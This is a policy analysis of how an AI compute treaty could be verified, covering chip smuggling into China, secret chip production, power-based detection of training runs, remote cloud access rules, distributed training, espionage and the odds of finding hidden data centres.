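Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and it tightened its rules in 2023. Smuggling past these controls is the best available evidence of how well a government can track chips when it has far more than satellites to work with. American officials can license exports, demand records from sellers and prosecute offenders. Nvidia also checks some of its customers' installations.

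Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but around a third of China's. Epoch AI reached it by two routes:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounted this for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for cases nobody had caught. The median result is 530,000.
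- **Resale.** Reporters had found dozens of sellers in China. Multiplying their number by the volume each might handle, and adding chips that buyers arranged to import themselves, gives about 700,000.

The first route depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and a range from 10 to 80 per cent, which alone changes the answer eightfold. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI accepts that none of the missing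 50,000 may have gone to China.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the method of the think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro case became public, and another indictment could presumably change it again.

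Analysts can use trade statistics to check chip flows without informers or inspectors. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. The method works because Chinese customs officers recorded the imports, but a government cheating on a treaty could stop publishing the figures. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

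On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it". Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia plans to use new tracking software. Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, with chips leaking out through customers of customers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating Megaspeed.

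In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of falsely claiming to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Even an honest count can be wrong. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used dummy equipment to get through audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

Three per cent is not a reliable estimate of the leak under a treaty, because the circumstances would differ. Reselling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police had no reason to stop it. Under a treaty that both governments wanted to keep, they would have one. If the Chinese government were cheating, it could offer smugglers money and protection, and the leak might be larger. The uncertainty would carry over. Even with legal powers, company records and criminal investigations behind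 the public evidence, the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, and the lowest is almost enough for three clusters of 100,000 chips each.

### A secret chip plant

A state that could neither buy nor smuggle enough chips might try to make them in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible for frontier AI chips at present, because the plants are too large and complex. They give little detail, but the conclusion seems right. The builder would need a secret supply of advanced memory and hundreds of specialised machines, many from foreign companies that would notice the order. New capacity takes years to build even for companies working openly, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes, so foreign analysts would have plenty of time to spot the construction.

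Secret production inside a known plant is more plausible. Suppose China wanted a hidden cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. An Ascend 950 has about half the power of an H100, so the cluster would need 200,000 of them. A standard wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies, and each chip uses two. If half of the dies work and a fifth of the finished chips fail in packaging, one wafer yields 28 chips. The cluster would take about 7,000 wafers, or 600 a month for a year. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips, and at a 70 per cent yield the same wafers would produce about 2.2 million of those, a small share of the tens of millions of phones Huawei sells. An outsider could easily attribute the missing phone chips to weak phone sales or a bad year for yields.

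For now, memory would be harder to divert. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese producers will supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, and the hidden cluster would use most of it. Huawei could fit ordinary memory instead, as in the 950PR, and accept slower chips. CXMT's HBM capacity may also grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, which would make a diversion of the same size much less noticeable.

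Other changes could make even a separate secret plant more realistic. China does not yet make its own advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects none before 2030. Once it does, monitors will no longer be able to use foreign sales records to count the machines in a fab. Huawei is also stacking logic dies to get more computing power out of older technology, starting with phone chips in 2026, and plans to do the same with AI chips in 2030. Export controls do not cover many of the machines this requires, and the Chinese company Naura introduced one of its own in March 2026. A monitor who counted only EUV machines would already miss every Ascend die that SMIC makes, much as inspectors looking for modern enrichment methods missed Iraq's calutrons.

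Koopmanschap and Barten add that a falling compute threshold would make secret chip production easier, because a violation would require fewer and simpler chips. They still expect a secret plant to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

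## What outsiders can learn about how computing power is used

A complete list of a country's data centres and chips would be enough to check compliance with the first rule of the example agreement, under which each side declares its large clusters. It would help much less with the second rule, which forbids large undeclared training runs, because the same 10,000 chips can process customers' queries in March, run permitted experiments in April and train a forbidden model from May to August. The building and its cooling towers would look the same throughout. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that satellite images may not be enough to verify how anyone is using AI.

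Inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron radiation, even though the two missiles had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that AI offers no comparable signal, since nothing measurable from outside reveals how a model will behave. That seems right about behaviour, but it is simpler to tell whether a group of chips is training a model at all, because training leaves physical traces.

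### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results before starting the next step. They draw perhaps 30 per cent less power during the exchange, so the cluster's demand rises and falls about once a second throughout the run, which often lasts weeks or months. Power use also varies when chips serve customers, which is called inference, but it has no steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and it sends large, regular bursts of data between the chips.

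Three studies from 2026 tested how reliably an observer could recognise these traces, each measuring at a different distance from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip to sample the current ten million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter at the point where electricity enters the building.

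| Study | Place of measurement | Test data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power input of the building | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

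Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time, which would mean some 300 false alarms at any moment in a cluster of 10,000 chips doing no training. A monitor would therefore have to look for many chips flagged together. That should be feasible, because the classifier recognised training spread over several chips at least 99.6 per cent of the time, even when the training was disguised.

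Disguising training usually slows it down or increases the computation it needs. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four methods, including mixing real training with decoy inference, and these disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The best disguise against the building meter was to vary the amount of work between exchanges, which blurs the rhythm. It didn't slow the chips, but in a small experiment the model needed 93 per cent more computation to perform equally well.

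Longer observation helps the monitor, but only up to a point. Kimpson and colleagues detected 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Nearly all the others would have escaped their test however long the monitoring lasted. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept those odds and pay for twice the computing. All these figures come from a model of a data centre's power use, and its inference component has not been checked against real measurements.

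### Meters inside and outside the fence

All three methods need access. Readings from inside the chip are trustworthy only if the operator cannot forge them, so they suit a cloud company watching its tenants much better than a government watching a foreign owner. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe must be within reach of the cable. The building meter is the least intrusive, but it must belong to the monitor and be safe from tampering.

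A foreign intelligence agency could not simply apply the same method to stolen electricity records. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues lengthened the averaging to one second, detection fell to about a third. A utility's hourly figures would average thousands of cycles together. A secret sensor on the power line might be fast enough, but none of the three studies tested one. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out demand without slowing the training, and operators have a legitimate reason to install them because swings in demand strain the grid.

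Recognising training is also not enough to show a violation, because the example agreement allows declared runs of any size and undeclared runs below the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would respond to permitted training too, and could not identify the run or its size. Some bulk inference has a similar rhythm to training. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful but too coarse to verify compliance by itself, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects it to be difficult against a state trying to evade it.

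The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer, which counts as inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it towards the better ones, also consists largely of running the model. A treaty that counted only conventional training would miss some of the computation that improves models.

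### Computing power rented abroad

Most AI development uses rented chips, which need not be in the user's country. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s from a Singaporean operator whose building is in Malaysia. A satellite can photograph the building, the Malaysian utility can measure its electricity use, and the operator knows who pays. An American analyst who searched only Chinese territory would not find these chips. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese users comes from chips rented in other countries.

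A cloud provider knows more about how its computing power is used than any satellite could show. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that providers already record the hardware each customer orders and the hours of use, and that some also record power draw and traffic between servers. A customer who keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for three months is probably training something large. But the provider would need the customer's consent to examine the training data or the settings of the run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) adds that customers' stated purposes are hard to check, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data.

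These records belong to a company. Its own government and the host country may be able to demand them, but a rival government would need an agreement or a spy to get them. A customer can also split a job among several providers, so that each sees only a part that looks ordinary. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that this will be hard to detect unless the providers share information.

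The United States is now trying to control such rentals through the sale of chips. Since October 2023 its rules had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

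1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. Under Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.
2. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
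3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
4. Access through an intermediary counts too. If a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips, it needs a licence at that point.
5. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's failure to provide enough information counts as a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

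Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The limit is less than a tenth of the example agreement's threshold, and the rule on linked data centres is aimed at an obvious way around it. But the rule mostly depends on who the customer is, which is easier to establish than what the customer is doing. The one major exception depends on use. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users, need no licence, so somebody has to judge whether the rented chips are really running one. Shell companies could defeat the ownership checks, much as they apparently did when TSMC made chips for Huawei.

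The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. Even if the rule survives, it covers only chips subject to American controls, and the records go to American officials and their suppliers. China would learn nothing from them about American companies, so a treaty would need more reciprocal disclosure, which host countries could partly provide. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

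### One training run on several sites

A state could also divide a training run among its own buildings. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses the changes and merges them with those from the other sites, so the connections between sites can be thousands of times slower.

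*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training of a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links, on computers that anyone could contribute. The model performed competitively with several centrally trained models, including some of Meta's LLaMA models. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

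In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated distributed training runs of up to two years on sites small enough to escape registration even under that draft. At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training cost about three times as much as training in one place but remained feasible. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the hardware alone would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one trained on an efficient central cluster with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Distributed training is therefore a serious threat to low FLOP thresholds and a weaker one to high thresholds, at least when the sites have to be tiny.

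Under the example agreement, the sites would not have to be small, and Rahman finds that larger sites avoid much of the lost efficiency. Even if the treaty counted linked chips as one cluster, an outsider might see only three data centres with 9,000 H100s each, exchanging encrypted data. Regular bursts of traffic might show that they were working together. But the sites training INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that operators could delay the exchanges to hide the pattern. Monitors who found one site might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Rahman's suggested remedies are mostly chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowers, which do not depend on finding a large building.

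### The same ability from less computing power

Even if nobody hides anything, a data centre's power draw becomes a weaker guide to what its models can do as training methods and chips improve. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, and the operations chips perform per watt keep growing 1.6-fold a year, the power needed to reach that ability in the same time will fall almost fivefold a year. A training run that needs 12 MW now, about what 10,000 H100s draw, would need 2.5 MW in a year and 0.5 MW in two.

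These rates are uncertain, and progress may come in jumps. The most capable models will probably still need very large sites, because developers use the savings to train better ones. So satellites may remain useful for years if the treaty is meant to slow the leading developers, but they become less useful every year if it is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

An outsider could learn about a better training method, such as the ones behind DeepSeek's R1, in advance only from its developers or from their files and messages.

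### Informers, intercepted messages and hackers

Espionage can uncover facts that no sensor can detect. Someone inside a project may know that a declared run is larger than its owner admits, how well the model did in tests, or whether the leadership intends to keep the agreement. Defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme and from Iraq supplied decisive evidence after years of satellite photography.

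Many people work on a large AI model, and any of them could reveal it to outsiders. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies have named for well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people such as construction and maintenance staff. However, a cheating state could choose a small, closely watched team, and automation may reduce the number of staff it needs. An undeclared run is also easier to keep secret than an undeclared building, because most of the technicians at a known data centre would have no reason to suspect that a particular run was forbidden.

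Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers: an American financial regulator that shared $83 million among three informants in one case. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because those informants reported to their own government under legal protection, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported to Washington would risk prosecution as a spy. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes work best if staff regularly meet the inspectors in person, which the host would have to allow. Without that access, a foreign government can still offer money and asylum, but it is then recruiting agents as intelligence agencies already do.

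Intercepted messages and payments may reveal large orders for hardware, unless the buyer hides behind shell companies. The movements of specialists can also be a clue. Meetings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians prompted the search for the Syrian reactor. A halt in publications may be revealing too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar halt would be a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

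Human sources can also lie. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used his account in its case for the 2003 war. He later admitted inventing it. An AI programme would be easy to misrepresent because test results and training logs are files that can be faked. A government could leak false reports of success to deter a rival or of failure to reassure one, and a company might exaggerate to impress investors.

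Physical evidence can expose some of these deceptions, as when American analysts matched the photographs from Syria to the building's windows and doors. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight months at half the chips' theoretical 16-bit speed, or nearly four with faster 8-bit arithmetic. If an informer reports such a run at a site with that many chips, but thermal images show that the site opened six weeks ago, the report is wrong or part of the run took place elsewhere.

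Network intrusion could give the most direct evidence, because a hacker inside a developer's systems might read the training logs. But the same access could let the hacker copy the model, corrupt it or stop the run. A victim who discovers the intrusion can't tell what the intruder intended, and may reasonably assume the worst if its rivals have openly discussed sabotage. Hacking to monitor a treaty could therefore provoke the kind of crisis the treaty is meant to prevent. Planting a device in a data centre carries a similar risk. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space in the same data centres, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device or alter the hardware.

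Governments that had no part in the spying would also find it hard to check the results. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement including the United States and China, other members might rely on the two countries to watch each other. Those members would still have to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

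## How likely a hidden data centre is to be found

Informers, meters and intercepted messages are most useful when investigators already have a building or project to investigate. Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared data centres as a separate goal of verification, alongside accounting for what known data centres do. This goal also covers large collections of chips spread over many places.

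Most public evidence about satellites and data centres comes from measuring sites whose locations were already known, such as those in Ajman and Memphis that the Federation of American Scientists studied. Estimates of a known site's size can be wrong, usually by less than a factor of two. A search of a whole country can miss a data centre entirely or wrongly flag thousands of other buildings, and accurate measurements of known sites are little guide to how often either mistake would happen.

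### How much an open search has found

Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database of sites covered 46 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide presumably in part because the world total is estimated from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier figure of 15 per cent, so the share covered has roughly tripled while the stock of chips also grew fast.

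If the stock is now about 50 million H100-equivalents, the catalogued sites hold some 23 million. The other 27 million would be enough for 270 clusters of 100,000. Hardly any of these chips are likely to be secret, and Epoch AI would have found more of them with different priorities. It gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

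However, few owners were trying to hide the sites it did find, so the 46 per cent is not the chance of finding any particular hidden site. The figure is also a share of compute, and the share of buildings is probably much lower, since Colossus 2 alone has as much compute as a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's methods are also a reason for caution, because it mostly learns of data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media or other people's databases, and then uses satellite images to locate them precisely. It does discover some during the search itself. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but they already had a reason to look at that park. American analysts similarly found the Syrian reactor by searching a region that other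 intelligence had pointed to.

Searching the whole world without such a lead is possible for some kinds of site. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps solar and wind farms from satellite images, describes an earlier global survey of solar installations that processed 550 terabytes of images. The survey took a million hours of ordinary processor time and 20,000 hours on graphics chips. A government could easily supply this much computing, since a hundred graphics chips would finish their 20,000 hours in little over a week. It is harder to collect enough labelled examples from different landscapes and to remove the false positives. Solar farms are a fairly easy target, because they stand in the open and their owners do not disguise them.

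### One test of automatic recognition

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies sites in satellite images as data centres or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips.

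"Reliably" is a strong word for this evidence, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites they tested, and a perfect score means much less if there were only a few. If software recognises all of 10 sites, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The lower limit rises to 90 per cent after 30 successes out of 30, and to 97 per cent after 100 out of 100.

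The four misses are similarly weak evidence about small sites. Software that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which recognition starts to fail could be well below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the number of false alarms either. Readers need that number to judge the search method, because software that flagged every building with large cooling equipment would also have recognised all the big data centres. Finally, Clymer could only score the software on sites whose identity he knew, so the test presumably included no data centre that someone had successfully hidden.

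Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious in their list of limitations. They note that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest detectable site. With more effort, smaller sites might be found, and intelligence agencies may have methods that do not appear in open research.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

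Apart from the test, Koopmanschap and Barten have a physical argument for why detection gets harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on how unusual the cooling equipment looks on a building of a given size.

A site of 100,000 chips would probably be difficult to conceal, because it needs more than 100 MW of power and is a major construction project. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's campus in Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. That campus is several times larger, but even a fraction of its workforce would be difficult to keep quiet.

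A data centre with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so it is rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore suspicious, though the same towers would attract less attention beside a large factory.

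A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Such units cool 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no outward feature that would distinguish the container. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so there are fewer other sources of information about them.

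The argument is convincing, but it is really about megawatts, so the largest cluster that could escape the satellites will grow as chips improve.

All these judgements apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide, but a treaty monitor would mostly be looking for sites that someone has. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when owners try to conceal them, and they describe active concealment as "under-investigated". A government could study concealment by having one team disguise a data centre on its own territory and another search for it, but no such exercise appears to be public.

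### Ten thousand suspects

Even good software flags an unmanageable number of buildings when its target is rare. Suppose a country has a million industrial buildings, one of which is an undeclared data centre, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Analysts then have about 10,000 flagged buildings to check. Assuming the software never misses a data centre, each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the undeclared one.

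A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would be quite good. If analysts flagged every building with a cooling tower, and 3 per cent of a million buildings had one, they would have 30,000 suspect buildings before checking whether any tower was unusually large.

Ten thousand buildings are far too many for spies to visit, but one analyst could check images of them all in about a year, at ten minutes each. The analyst would probably dismiss most of them. The rest would look like data centres to a person as well, and more photographs of the same kind would not help much to identify them.

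Other kinds of evidence could. Suppose the analysts next look at heat or electricity use, and then at records of ownership and purchases. In this invented example, each of these two checks wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the innocent buildings, and each of the three stages has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the data centre:

| After checking | Innocent buildings left | Chance the data centre is still on the list |
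|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10,000 | 90% |
| Heat or electricity use | 500 | 81% |
| Ownership and purchases | 25 | 73% |

A government could watch 25 buildings closely, but there is a 27 per cent chance that the checks used to narrow the list have wrongly excluded the data centre. Analysts can lower that risk by loosening the checks, but they then have more buildings to investigate.

### Shared blind spots

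The table multiplies the error rates as if the checks failed for unrelated reasons, which understates how many innocent buildings would stay on the list. A cryptocurrency mine resembles an AI data centre in its cooling, heat and electricity use, and its owner also buys computers in bulk, so it could pass all three checks. If the country had a hundred mines and non-AI data centres and most of them passed, the final list would be several times longer than 25. The table also overstates the risk of losing a real AI data centre. If the checks tend to miss the same sites, a data centre that passes one is more likely to pass the rest, and its chance of staying on the list is above the 73 per cent in the last column.

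Shared failures are more dangerous when monitors rely on one method to catch what another misses. Suppose three methods each miss 20 per cent of hidden data centres. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same site only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose one hidden site in ten is disguised well enough to defeat every method, and the methods fail independently on the rest. Each method can still miss 20 per cent of sites overall, but about 10 per cent of sites escape all three. Someone who tested the methods separately would get the same results in both cases, and could underestimate the share of sites that escape all three by a factor of more than ten.

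Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, which is reasonable for sites nobody is hiding. But a state that disguises a building would probably try to hide its electricity supply too, so the two methods would tend to fail together. Searchers can also share a wrong assumption, as they did about Iraq's calutrons.

Evidence from people is more likely to fail for different reasons, since disguising a roof does not stop an engineer from talking. But it is not completely independent, because a government that takes great care over a building's appearance will presumably also be careful about whom it employs.

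### What concealment weakens and what it leaves

Teague and colleagues compared several ways of hiding a large cluster and expect an ordinary industrial building to be the easiest, because deliveries and staff arriving there would attract little attention. They think an underground site would be easier to run than one on the seabed, because technicians could reach the hardware. They add that after construction, both kinds of land site may be easier to detect than an underwater one.

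Hiding a data centre mostly weakens the signs that depend on its appearance. It still needs a source of electricity, and nearly all of that electricity leaves as heat. Epoch AI points out that the cooling system needs access to the outside air to release this heat. An owner can release it less conspicuously, but that is likely to require more equipment or make the cooling less efficient. Building underground adds the cost of digging, and satellites recorded the digging at Fordow. The owner also needs a supplier for the chips and people to install and repair them.

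Elaborate precautions to hide a data centre can arouse suspicion. Teague and colleagues give the example of a state that closes an area of sea or refuses a treaty clause on underwater surveys. On land, an unexplained security zone around a warehouse might also look suspicious, but governments have many legitimate secrets, so a monitor could not treat every guarded building as a violation.

A state could also divide the chips among smaller sites, which would each be harder to find but more numerous. If it had ten sites, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be 65 per cent. Finding the first might also make the others easier to find, as when Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi from an earlier example in Indiana. But if all ten sites share a disguise that works, the number of sites hardly affects the chance of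 discovery. Dividing the chips would also slow communication between them.

A determined state could probably hide a cluster of 10,000 chips, but doing so would take more money and time than building it openly. Both must rise with the size of the cluster, but there is too little public evidence to estimate them or to say how far concealment reduces the chance of discovery.

### Time to train and time to detect

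A high chance of eventual discovery is of limited use if the forbidden training run finishes first. The length of a run follows from the size of the cluster:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. For 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, at 989 trillion operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation:

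10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Faster 8-bit arithmetic would halve this. The same formula gives these times for the other sizes:

| H100s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 80 years | 10 months |

At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a single cluster too small for satellites to recognise is also too slow to be of much use to a cheater, whereas at 10²⁴ even a cluster that fits into a container could exceed the limit within a year. The higher limit will not keep this advantage for long. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after two years 1,000 H100s could produce in about 11 months what takes them eight years today.

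Construction gives the searchers more time. Epoch AI puts it at around two years for the Abilene campus, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. If the chance of discovery in a year is constant, then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years available

For a run of 29 days on 100,000 H100s, the chance that someone finds the site before the run ends is as follows:

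| Yearly chance of discovery | Two years of construction | 122 days of construction | Site already built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| 80% | 96% | 49% | 12% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. The known secret weapons programmes took between about one and sixteen years to be discovered, which fits the first two rows better than the last. A data centre of this size uses far more power than a centrifuge plant, so the odds of finding it may be better. Discovery is also probably more likely during construction than later, because earthworks and crowds of workers are visible, which would improve the searchers' odds in the first column.

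The table also leaves out the time needed to respond once the site is found. If the other government needs six months to confirm the discovery, consult its allies and respond, the first column falls to 30, 67 and 92 per cent. The other two columns fall to zero, because those projects take less than six months from start to finish. In these cases, deciding faster would help at least as much as having better satellites.

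A cheater might prefer a smaller cluster, but a site with 10,000 H100s needs ten months for the same run, so it is exposed for ten times as long once the run starts. It is safer only if its chance of discovery in any given month is less than a tenth of the larger site's. That is possible because a 10 MW building is much less conspicuous, particularly if the owner disguises it.

The deadline also depends on what the hidden chips are used for. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. The group expects the two governments to locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using sales records and each other's auditors. It assumes that China might use the other 1.5 per cent to build a military AI, and calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to improve itself enough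 to give China a decisive advantage.

If the stock were 50 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5 per cent would be 750,000, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in four days at 40 per cent utilisation. The two results are compatible, because a single large run is a much smaller goal than a decisive advantage. Even if searchers had only a 20 per cent chance of finding the site each year, they would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. Outside monitoring could therefore be too slow to prevent an illegal run but still quick enough to prevent the outcome the treaty was meant to avoid. But the estimate of a decade comes from a scenario in which hidden projects fall behind for lack of compute. They might need much less time if they obtained a better algorithm.

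### Data centres older than the treaty

The last column of the table is the worst case for the searchers, and a state can bring it about by building before the treaty takes effect. Negotiations can last for years, so the state would have plenty of warning. Searchers cannot watch construction that finished before monitoring began, as Teague and colleagues noted of underwater sites. The chips could also predate the treaty, and a new register would not automatically include the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers have brought into China.

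Analysts can use archived satellite images to see when a suspicious building went up and what stood outside it before the roof was finished, as the Americans did with the Syrian reactor. But someone has to suspect the building first, and analysts can't go back to take sharper pictures or interview the workers during construction.

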